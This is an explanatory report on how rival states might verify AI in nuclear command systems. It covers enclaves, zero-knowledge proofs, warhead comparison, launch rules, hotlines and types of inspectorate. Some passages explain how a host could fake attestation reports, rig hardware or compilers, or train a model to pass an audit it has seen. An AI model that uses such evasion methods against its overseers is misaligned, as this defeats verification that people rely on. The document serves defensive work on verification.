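Suppose inspectors want to know how often the language model in part 3 of the example system repeats an error planted in a warning report. The host will not hand over the weights, and the inspectors will not hand over their 500 test reports, because the host could train the model to pass the test. Both sides first read a short test program and agree on its hash. After the enclave proves that it is running that program, the host sends it the encrypted weights and the inspectors send it the encrypted reports. The program runs the test and releases one agreed score, for example that the model repeated the error 31 times.

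Even a score can reveal how the model handled a single report, if inspectors run the test again without that report and compare the two scores. To prevent this, the agreement would have to limit the number of runs or round the results.

### Why a rival may not trust the chip

Attestation and enclaves are fast, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that users have to trust the hardware vendor and its implementation of the enclave. A bank can usually accept that, but nuclear rivals have more reason to refuse because the best-known makers of such chips, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are American.

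If the United States is the host, Chinese inspectors would have to trust the American company that vouches for the report's signature. An employee acting for the government could certify a false key, and a machine with that key could falsely report that it was running the software the treaty required. If China is the host and uses the same chips, it would have to worry that a hidden function in them might send its secrets out. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which the company denied.

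Governments have sabotaged other countries' security equipment before. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred countries, and rigged many of the machines so the two agencies could read the buyers' messages.

The host also keeps the computer in its own building for years. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 placed between the processor and its memory. They recovered the keys that sign attestation reports on fully updated Intel machines. A host with such a key could run any software and report that it was running the declared version. Makers of these chips mostly promise protection against malicious software, but an arms inspection needs protection against physical tampering by the computer's owner.

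One workaround is to use two chips, one from each side's industry, and accept a report only if both agree. Faking the report would then require help from both industries. But two chips protect secrets less well than one, since either chip could leak them. The arrangement therefore suits the order system, where inspectors can run the test with dummy launch codes, much better than it suits a company's model weights.

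### What a zero-knowledge proof is

Hashes and attestation establish which program a machine holds. A zero-knowledge proof can establish something about what the program does, and the checker does not have to trust the prover's hardware. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, give the properties that such a proof needs. In terms of the order system, they are:

- **Completeness:** if the program really obeys the agreed rule, an honest host can convince an honest inspector.
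- **Soundness:** if it does not, a cheating host has only a negligible chance of convincing the inspector.
- **Zero knowledge:** the inspector learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the program.

One party can prove a fact to another without revealing the information behind it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston illustrate this with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012). Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they contain equal numbers of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those. If the totals match, the bags held equal numbers,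 but Bob cannot work out that number because he does not know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

If Alice's bags differ, she can rig one pair to make up the difference. This works only if Bob leaves that pair unopened, which has a one in ten chance. The proof depends on Bob choosing at random after Alice has committed herself.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, who devised the marble example, also devised a physical version for warheads, which they published in *Nature* in 2014. Their earlier paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), describes the method as follows. The host sends neutrons through a warhead towards an array of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there are no electronics to tamper with. The pattern of bubbles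 would show the warhead's interior, which the inspectors must not see.

The host therefore loads each detector with bubbles in advance. Suppose that both sides agree on a total of 1,000, the count that a detector would show with nothing in the beam. At one position, a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 600 bubbles. The host secretly preloads that detector with 400:

400 + 600 = 1,000

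Suppose 600 particles get through a genuine warhead at one position and 250 at a denser spot. The host preloads the first detector with 400 counts and the second with 750. If the warhead is genuine, every detector reads about 1,000, a number the inspectors knew before they arrived. If the host substitutes a false item that lets through 550 at the first position, the detector there reads 400 + 550 = 950.

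The host could try to make the false item pass by preloading 450 instead. To prevent this, the inspectors bring in a reference warhead that they believe to be genuine, perhaps one they picked from a deployed missile. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes with which object.

| Preload | With the genuine reference (600) | With the false item (550) |
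|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 450 | 1,050 | 1,000 |

A host that prepares one set with 400 and the other with 450 avoids detection only if the inspectors choose the pairing it hoped for. Its chance of avoiding detection is 1 in 2 for one round and 1 in 32 for five. In a talk at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, Glaser (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

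Neutron counts also vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected number. For an expected count of 1,000, this is about 32, so a count of 950 from one detector is weak evidence of a fake. A genuine warhead would give a count that low about 6% of the time. The average of 25 detectors typically varies by only about 6, so an average of 950 is very unlikely to be chance. In a simulation, Glaser and colleagues replaced tungsten rings in a test object with lead ones. They set a threshold that rejected 5% of genuine objects, which inspectors would then test again. With 60 to 65 detectors, the test missed the swap less than 1% of the time.

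The noise must not reveal the secret either. If the host preloaded exactly 400 bubbles every time, only the other 600 would vary, and the total would vary by about 24 instead of the 32 expected if all 1,000 did. Inspectors who measured the variation over many rounds could work out the 600. The preload must therefore vary at random in the same way as a real neutron count.

The method has worked in a laboratory on simple objects. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* describes an experiment that used aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead and involved no nuclear material. It used seven detectors and a total of about 1,200 bubbles. Three of four false arrangements stood out clearly. The fourth, with one steel cube swapped for aluminium, gave a result that the right cubes would produce by chance 1.3% of the time.

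Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, describe several weaknesses of the method in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015). It leaves open the initialization problem of the British-Norwegian exercises, because a set of empty containers would also match one another. A failed test can also reveal secret information. If the warhead stood slightly out of place, its edges would appear in the counts, and if the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspectors would see the preload itself, which is the negative of the secret picture. One measurement of a warhead may also take hours, so inspectors can't easily repeat it thousands of times, as mathematicians can with their tests.

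Since no neutrons pass through a program, a proof about software has to start from something the host has deposited, normally a hash.

### Proofs about programs

The host's statement about its order program would take roughly this form: "I know a number r and a program m such that H(r, m) = c, and m passes the agreed analysis." The inspectors see c and the rules of the analysis, but not r or m, and they can check the proof on their own computers at home.

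In 2021 Zhiyong Fang and three other computer scientists showed how to do this with static analysis, a family of methods for finding facts about a program without running it. A static analysis might trace every route through the program and record which instructions can follow which. For the order program, the useful fact would be that every route to the instruction that sends an order passes through the code check first. If the analysis cannot establish whether a fact holds, it rejects the program, which is how it avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem.

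Fang and colleagues proved the result of one such analysis on a program of 2,000 lines in just under half an hour. The proof was 128 bytes long and took about a millisecond to check. An order program might be about as long, and half an hour per update is short for a military that spends months testing each version.

Producing such proofs has also become much faster. In 2015 Marleau and colleagues wrote that proving knowledge of a message with a given hash could take hours or days. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports 2.8 microseconds for the main part of proving each basic step of a modern hash function. A one-megabyte program needs about 17,000 such steps, so this part of the proof would take about a twentieth of a second. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the newer system does not yet hide the message.

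Some proof systems with very short proofs need secret random numbers during setup, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Rival governments can generate the numbers jointly, so that no one can forge proofs as long as at least one side destroys its share. Each government then needs to trust only itself, which isn't possible under any arrangement that relies on a single maker's chips.

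The rule being proved can reveal secrets even if the proof does not. A rival can learn something about how fast the host expects to act from a public rule that a launch code stays valid for five minutes. The host would need to choose a rule it could accept its rivals knowing.

Perry and Zhukov use zero-knowledge proofs for the warhead records in their system. When a warhead moves, the host proves that the new entry follows from the old one under the treaty's rules, without revealing where the warhead went. The proof shows, for example, that it did not go to an undeclared place. A host could use the same method on its software records to prove that every installed version had passed the agreed analysis.

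### Proofs about AI models

Nobody can yet prove that a rule holds for every possible input to a large neural network. A host can prove the narrower claim that a model with a given commitment produced a given answer to a given question.

Liang and colleagues turn this into a test. The model's owner commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so the owner cannot adjust the model to suit them. The owner then runs the model and proves its score. Inspectors could use this test to measure how the language model in the example system responds to reports of a false alarm, as they could with an enclave, but without relying on anyone's chip. The host sees the questions, so inspectors need new ones for each test.

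The proofs take a lot of computation because the prover has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. Xia and colleagues cite zkLLM, an earlier system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for a model of that size and 512 tokens, though only for the main operations. Solberg, of the company MoonMath.ai, has a system, Sable, that produces proofs for a model with 32 billion weights on one graphics chip. He also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that handles a model with 401 billion weights.

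| System | Weights in the model | Reported speed | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | Main operations for 512 tokens in 131 seconds | Yes, by design |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | Yes |

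These figures come from each system's own developers, except FlashProve's, which come from the developer of a competing system. Xia and colleagues warn that such results are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, security level and length of text. For example, FlashProve normally checks only one new token for each stretch of 1,024, while Sable checks a whole reply. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework meant to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still calls such systems "early-stage infrastructure".

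Even so, cost is no longer the main objection for an arms inspection. At Sable's price, a few hundred test questions would add little to the cost of an inspection. Speed would matter if every summary needed a proof before the leader could read it, since a minute and a half is half the time available for a three-minute decision. But the host can produce proofs in peacetime or after an exercise.

Sable's proofs would be of limited use to inspectors. Each proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model, so he intends the system for open ones. A government that already has a copy of an open model could run it again, which takes about a fortieth of the time. FlashProve, which hides the weights, is closer to what an AI company would accept. According to Solberg, its developers checked the method's mathematics by computer but only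 tested the programs that carry it out.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights, and offers a faster alternative in which committing to the calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds. The alternative replaces cryptographic guarantees with assumptions about how different models' internal values differ. That might satisfy a customer checking a chatbot provider, but a state has far more resources and motivation to look for a model that breaks the assumptions.

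Most of these systems also show the checker the question and the answer. That is fine for invented test reports, but a host could not use the systems on real intelligence without revealing it. A valid proof shows only that the declared model wrote the summary, and it would be valid even if the model had made something up.

### The proved program and the installed program

A proof about m does not show that the command post is running m. The host could issue a true proof about one order program and run a different one. To rule this out, inspectors would need to check that the hash c in the proof matches both what a trusted device reads from the order system's storage and what the computer loaded when it started. They would then need to trace the wires from that computer to the missile, as in an inspection of verification zones, to make sure that no second computer can do the same job.

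A hash of the source code would miss an altered library, as in the first attack that Vavrek and colleagues simulated. It would also miss changes to firmware, hardware or the settings that tell a program which library to load. Computers run a translated version of the source code, and in 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a rigged translation program could add a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source. The host should therefore commit to the translated version, with its libraries and settings, and prove its statement about that version.

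AI models have another version of this problem because proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips normally use rounded decimals whose last digits can depend on the order in which the chip adds them. Sable first converts a model to whole-number arithmetic. On one standard text, the converted model's preferred next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. A proof about the converted model is not evidence about the original, so the host would have to use the converted model in its command post and accept any loss of quality.

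The last difficulty is the statement itself. "A human authorises every launch" is not something a computer can check. The nearest formal rule for the order system might be:

**If the system sends order o at second t, then the correct code for o arrived from the keypad at some second e, with t − 300 ≤ e ≤ t.**

Small changes to this rule matter a great deal. If it didn't tie the code to a particular order, a leader could approve one strike and the system could send another. The current wording would let one code release the same order many times within five minutes, so the rule should also say that each code works only once. The rule would also have to cover a deputy who takes over if the leader dies, and a backup system in an aircraft.

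Even a perfect version of the rule would refer to a signal from the keypad, not to a person, so inspectors would still have to open the keypad. Mathematicians can prove the rule only after negotiators agree on who may hold a code, how long it stays valid and what it authorises.

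## What can states share when they will not allow inspections?

A government that refuses inspections can still tell its rivals about its nuclear command system by publishing rules, describing procedures or reporting accidents, and it can decide how much to reveal. Rivals would have to take most of this on trust, which matters less if the government has no reason to break any promises it makes.

### Would leaders keep the promise anyway?

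In mid-2021 Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the United States promise not to use AI to decide on nuclear use. He told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found this odd and wondered why anyone would let AI make that decision. Their reaction points to the main argument for doing without verification, which is that an AI able to launch nuclear weapons by itself would take away the most important decision a leader can make. If no leader wants that, a ban needs little checking. Perry World House also describes launch by algorithm as something governments have found relatively easy to disavow, although they have not formally renounced it.

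The Soviet Union came closest to building a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered one but decided against it. They instead built Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and leaves the decision to a small bunker crew if headquarters falls silent after a nuclear attack. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on Perimeter, later told Americans that a senior official has to switch it on during a crisis. If the crew decides to launch, it fires command rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets fly across the country and send launch orders to the surviving missiles.

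Soviet leaders refused to let a machine decide whether to launch, as the argument predicts. But they also wanted their country to retaliate if they were killed, and by then they would have no control left to lose. Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely, because leaders who received an unclear warning could switch it on and wait instead of launching at once. A cautious government could therefore have a good reason to automate much of its launch sequence.

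Some Americans have also considered automating nuclear retaliation because they fear a strike that kills the leadership. In 2019 the nuclear strategy specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too little time to respond, and suggested an AI-based system with responses decided in advance. Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected the idea. Automation should be more tempting to a state with a few missiles and one vulnerable capital than to the United States, whose submarines would survive almost any attack. North Korea's law on automatic retaliation suggests that its leaders are tempted.

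The argument is weakest for decision support, because leaders who rely on a machine's advice may never notice that they have given anything up. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute saw signs that both China and the United States were integrating AI further into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

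Some evidence points the other way. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a crisis exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, ran in a study for the US State Department. The players trusted human advisers more than AI tools. However, the researchers suspect that this distrust may fade as people get used to AI. Some players who would not act on the tools' output still wanted to keep them running during the crisis to see how accurate they were. If the tools had done well, those players would have had a reason to rely on them the next time.

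Self-interest therefore makes it fairly believable that a state whose leaders expect to survive a first strike will keep a promise not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself in peacetime. Outside peacetime, or when leaders do not expect to survive, rivals need another reason for confidence.

### What a state could disclose

IST's study sorts confidence-building measures into four groups, which are limits on the use of AI, standards for safety and responsible use, better communication, and exchanges of knowledge. Within each group, the measures range from a remark by one official (the study cites Shanahan's rejection of an American "dead hand") to an agreement among many states. The range for testing extends to common standards backed by inspections, so the most demanding measures amount to verification.

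Perry World House started a project in November 2026 to find measures that both China and the United States might accept. It doubts that Cold War treaties can be rebuilt for three nuclear peers and hopes to use the current interest in AI safety instead.

The table applies seven proposed measures to a state that admits no inspectors.

| Measure | What the state discloses | What stays secret | What a sceptical rival learns |
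|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of prohibited uses | Jobs it will not give to AI | What its systems do now | What the state will say in public |
| Shared definitions | What it means by "control" | Whether its own systems qualify | Which practices the promise still allows |
| Testing standards | Faults it tests for, and the pass mark | Its scores | Ideas for its own tests |
| Authorisation procedures | Which offices must agree to a launch | Names, codes, timings and places | A description that later evidence could contradict |
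| Notice of incidents | What happened and when | The weakness behind it | An explanation of something it may have seen |
| Hotline | Whatever the caller chooses to say | Everything else | Whether anyone answers, and how fast |
| Joint exercise on a fictional system | How its officials reason in an invented crisis | Real systems and plans | How the other side uses its terms, unless the players are acting |

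### Red lines and definitions

In September 2026 an American and a Chinese expert published proposals for both governments. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would ban AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. When AsiaOne reported on the proposals that month, neither government had publicly endorsed them.

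Sisson's rule would still let a person order such an attack. If a country's warning computers failed during a crisis, the country would know only that, if its rival was responsible and had kept its word, someone had caused the failure deliberately.

Jiang also wants shared definitions, but agreeing on them may be harder than it sounds. In the IST exercise, even people from the same country used the same words differently. AI researchers use "explainability" for technical methods that make a model's workings clearer, while officials often used it to mean that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its answer. Such confusion would be more likely between two governments negotiating through interpreters.

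A good definition of control takes away a state's excuses without revealing its secrets. Suppose both sides agree that a leader is in control only if he or she has a source of information besides the AI. The state in the example system could then no longer claim that a leader who sees only the language model's one-page summary is in control. Its rival still wouldn't know what the leader sees, but a defector's account or a leaked document would be enough to show a violation.

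The three largest nuclear powers do not mention AI in any of the four points of their 19 November declaration, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, which could include AI, and China's foreign minister said that officials from the three countries would stay in contact, according to The Korea Times.

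### Sharing the test but not the score

Players in the IST exercise worried that rivals would skip tests in the rush to install AI. They saw an advantage in helping a rival test properly, since a more reliable nuclear command system is less likely to start a war by mistake. But they feared that sharing too much detail would help the rival improve its weapons. The technical experts among them thought states could agree on open standards without revealing sensitive methods.

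A standard for the warning software in the example system might require tests against sunlight on clouds, the rising Moon and a training tape loaded by accident, all publicly known causes of false alarms. It might also limit the number of false alarms and require a separate team to run the tests. The host would keep its scores secret, because an attacker who learned that the software misses one in twenty missiles on a low flight path would know which path to choose.

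Unlike a declaration, a published standard can be useful even to a rival that believes nothing the host says, because the rival can run the tests it describes on its own software. Publishing a standard doesn't prove that the host follows it.

### Describing who may give the order

States can describe their launch procedures selectively, as India did in January 2003. Its government announced that only a political council under the prime minister could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it had approved "alternate chains of command" for retaliation. It did not say who was in those chains, so it disclosed that it had a plan for the death of its leaders without identifying the people an attacker would have to kill to defeat that plan.

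The example state could announce that each launch requires both a code from the leader or a named deputy and two officers at the silo. This would reveal nothing about where the command post is or how fast it reacts, but it would give foreign intelligence services something definite to check. If they later intercepted messages from a drill in which one officer launched alone, they would know the state had lied. Claiming that "humans remain in control" is much less risky for a government, because almost nothing a spy could find would clearly contradict it.

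### Reporting accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other at once about certain dangerous events, including an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. They also have to report unidentified objects that their warning systems detect, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no expiry date, and its language would cover an AI that corrupted a warning network, but China is not a party to it.

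Notifying another state does little good if the notice doesn't reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a submarine-launched missile. The alarm reached Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated his nuclear briefcase.

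A rival may also suspect that a report of an accident is a cover story for an attack. The report is more convincing if it arrives before the rival has noticed anything, because a government trying to hide an attack would rather stay quiet. Reports of small faults in calm years would give each side a record for judging reports made during a crisis.

### The American-Chinese channel

The newest arrangement of this kind dates from Xi's visit to Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their official texts, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ little except in whether they call the technology "SI"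 or AI. The governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

The texts do not define "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the hotline. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in the same article, called a hotline a possible step in the right direction, but doubted that either government could assure the other that runaway AI agents in its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack.

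Before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He was referring to tests done before companies release their models, which would not cover what a military does with a model afterwards.

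The leaders came back from Shenzhen with little more in writing. Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, The Korea Times reports. Nine days later, Udinmwen notes, their understanding on military AI was still unexplained. As far as is publicly known, nobody has used the incident channel in a real emergency. The two presidents' next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

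Jiang wants a separate military hotline for AI incidents. A government could use it to tell the other side that a strange operation was an accident, that nobody had authorised it, or that it was still investigating. There is little reason for confidence in the existing military line. Chinese officials did not take American calls about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response. That may take days, but a nuclear warning may leave only minutes to respond.

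Officials could prepare for this by agreeing now on a few standard messages and on who may answer without asking the leadership. They could also test the line every week. The operators of the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages around the clock, including passages from literature, so both governments knew it worked.

### Practising on an invented system

An exercise would show whether such rules work under pressure. In one exercise, IST's researchers gave players invented AI tools. "CasX", meant to limit casualties, caused little concern, but "DialY", which estimated the risk of escalation, was much more controversial. A technical expert pointed out that the danger depended on how people used a tool. A false warning of an attack may do no harm if people treat it as an idea to check, but it is far more dangerous if they take it as confirmation.

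American and Chinese officers could play through a false alarm on the six-part example system in the same way. The organisers might plant an error in the warning software, let the language model repeat it, and see which side used the hotline, when, and what it said. Nobody would have to mention a real radar or command post. Each side would have to assume that the other's officers were on their best behaviour, but it would still be useful to discover that the two sides understood "under investigation" differently.

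### Sharing an idea without the design

The United States has helped other countries control their nuclear weapons without giving them American designs. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. He explained what they did but not how to build or defeat them.

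The Soviet Union later used coded locks too, though it is unclear how much the American hint influenced this. Soviet engineers could judge for themselves whether a coded lock would stop a rogue officer, so the Soviet Union didn't have to trust McNaughton to benefit from his idea. The disclosure had a drawback for the United States, because Soviet planners learned from it that cutting off the codes might keep some American weapons in Europe from being used.

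American officials went further with France. In the early 1970s, US law restricted what they could tell the French about weapon design, so they used a method called "negative guidance". French experts described what they planned to do, and the Americans told them when an approach was wrong. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed the arrangement in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 1989.

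The French had to speak first, so the Americans learned a good deal about their programme. The Americans also revealed information, because every "no" narrowed the choices. Twenty yes-or-no answers can in principle pick out one design from about a million (2²⁰), so the method protects a secret only if the questions are few or broad. The guidance also helped France build better missiles and warheads, not just safer ones, which the United States could accept in an ally but hardly in China or Russia.

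Rivals could use a narrower version for AI. A Chinese engineer might describe a plan to test whether a language model repeats planted errors, and an American might answer that the plan would miss errors spread across several reports. Neither would show the other any software. The Chinese side could check the advice with its own experiment, which would protect it from being deliberately misled.

The United States later became more hesitant. In 2007 David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times that the Clinton administration had declined to share the lock technology with China in the early 1990s because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration considered offering it to Pakistan, whose arsenal many American experts thought vulnerable to terrorists. It decided that the law did not allow this, and some officials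 again feared revealing too much.

Pakistan, for its part, suspected that American locks might contain a secret switch to disable its weapons. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and a training centre. Software from a rival would raise the same suspicion, so a Chinese or Russian command post is unlikely ever to run an American safety tool. China and Russia would find it easier to accept an American list of things to test for.

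### When a promise tells a rival something

How much a declaration reveals depends on who would make it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that a state keeps AI out of launch decisions. Let a be the chance that a state which does so would make a certain declaration, and b the chance that a state which doesn't would make it anyway. After hearing the declaration, the rival should put the chance at

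**0.6a / (0.6a + 0.4b)**

A public promise is easy to make, so a might be 0.95 and b might be 0.90. The rival's estimate would then rise only from 60% to 61%. With the same invented figures, silence would lower it to 43%, so refusing to make a promise that everyone else has made can reveal more than making it. However, a government may have other reasons for silence, such as a general dislike of commitments.

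In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check what the other's missile computers contained, and crews could reload the old targets within minutes. The change made accidental launches somewhat less dangerous, because an American missile would have come down in the ocean, but it was very weak evidence of either country's intentions.

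During IST's exercise, some players suggested telling the adversary that their own AI systems were still at the research stage. The adversary could not have checked whether this was true, and a state that had already installed such systems would have had a strong incentive to say the same.

To be believed, a signal has to cost a cheating state more than an honest one. Economists and political scientists call this a costly signal. If B is what the state gains from being believed, the signal works when

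**cost to an honest state < B < cost to a cheating state**

Suppose that B is 10. An honest state might lose 6 by fitting hand-operated switches in the launch circuit, mostly through expense and slower launches. A state that relies on automatic retaliation would lose far more, perhaps 20, because the switches would make its system useless. Only the honest state would fit them, because its loss is smaller than B.

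In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The political scientist Andrew Kydd counts this among the signals that persuaded the West of his peaceful intentions, because a state planning an invasion would have needed those forces. Western governments could also observe the tanks being withdrawn.

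Few signals about command software are both visible to rivals and risky or expensive to fake. A law with criminal penalties makes cheating riskier in a country where officials might refuse illegal orders or talk to the press, but much less so where courts and newspapers obey the government. A state could also buy more command aircraft or mobile headquarters, which satellites can see and which would make automatic retaliation less necessary, but rivals might take them as preparation for fighting a nuclear war. The switches in the silos would be better evidence, but rivals cannot see them from outside, and letting rivals in to look would be an inspection.

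## Who would inspect, how often and under what rules?

Tracing the wires behind a launch switch takes the same skill whoever does it. But a host would reveal far more about its technology by letting a rival's officer do it than by using one of its own engineers, while the rival would trust its own officer's findings far more than the engineer's.

### Four kinds of inspectorate

The United States and Russia inspected each other's missile bases with their own people, so neither had to persuade the other that a finding was honest. But whatever the inspectors notice goes straight to a government that might one day attack the site. Access also depends on relations between the two governments. Wasil and colleagues recount that when Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty's commission for disputes had not met since October 2021, and that the United States revoked the visas of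 Russian inspectors in June 2023.

An international body such as the IAEA reports to many governments, so countries without nuclear weapons could believe its findings too. But its staff come from many countries, and any of them could leak what they learn. The IAEA also relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites, as Baker notes, and those agencies choose which tips to pass on. If the IAEA's board finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council. That would achieve little against the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France, because each can veto the Council's response.

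If a neutral third state carried out the inspections, fewer people would learn the secrets. Norwegian experts have already practised inspecting a nuclear-armed state in exercises with Britain. Command software reveals little about how to build a bomb, so showing a country without nuclear weapons the software raises fewer legal problems than showing it a warhead.

Neutral inspectors did badly in Korea, though. The 1953 armistice set up a commission of Swedes, Swiss, Poles and Czechoslovaks to check that neither side brought in reinforcements or new types of weapons. Each side had nominated two of the countries, and the members quarrelled over what they found. In 1956 the American-led command expelled the inspection teams from the South. Neutrality is also hard to judge from outside. Crypto AG, which sold the rigged cipher machines, was a company from neutral Switzerland.

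The host could instead have its own security-cleared specialists do the inspections, without exposing its technology to foreigners. But the host can promote, sack or prosecute these specialists, so a rival has little reason to believe them when they report that the host is following the rules.

| Inspectorate | Who learns the secrets | Who can put pressure on it | Who would believe a good report |
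|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | The likeliest attacker | Its own government | The rival, but not necessarily anyone else |
| International body | Staff from many countries | Large members and those that pay most | Most countries, if the staff had enough access |
| Neutral third state | A few foreigners and perhaps their government | Either rival, through trade or defence ties | Both rivals, while they still consider it neutral |
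| Vetted specialists in the host country | Nobody abroad | The host | The host's own public, perhaps |

Governments have accepted the strictest verification rules in treaties between two rivals. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. They did this at a two-day research event that the Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026. The score combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access have the largest weights, at 2.0 each. Whether inspections start automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover have weights of 1.5 each. The inspectors' independence and the provisions for national technical means have smaller weights.

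| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty (1987) | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored on average 14 points higher than those on low-risk ones, though there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the top scores mainly to political symmetry, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other. They found weaker verification in agreements among many states, even for equally dangerous weapons.

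The team chose the weights itself, though users can change them in its online tool, and the low weight for independence favours treaties whose parties inspect each other. The score also measures written rules, so New START came second even though its inspections had stopped in 2020. The Antarctic Treaty came near the bottom although its inspectors may visit any station at any time. The result is still a reason to expect more from mutual inspection than from a new world agency, but inspections would be less symmetrical with China, which has a smaller arsenal. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect states to accept reporting duties and triggered checks more easily than deep access to systems.

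### The Huawei centre

Britain tried the fourth kind of inspectorate on equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British telephone networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned it and paid its staff, who numbered 38 in 2018. The British government vetted them to the level it requires of intelligence officers. New recruits worked under escort until they passed the vetting, which typically took six months, and a recruit who failed had to leave, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019).

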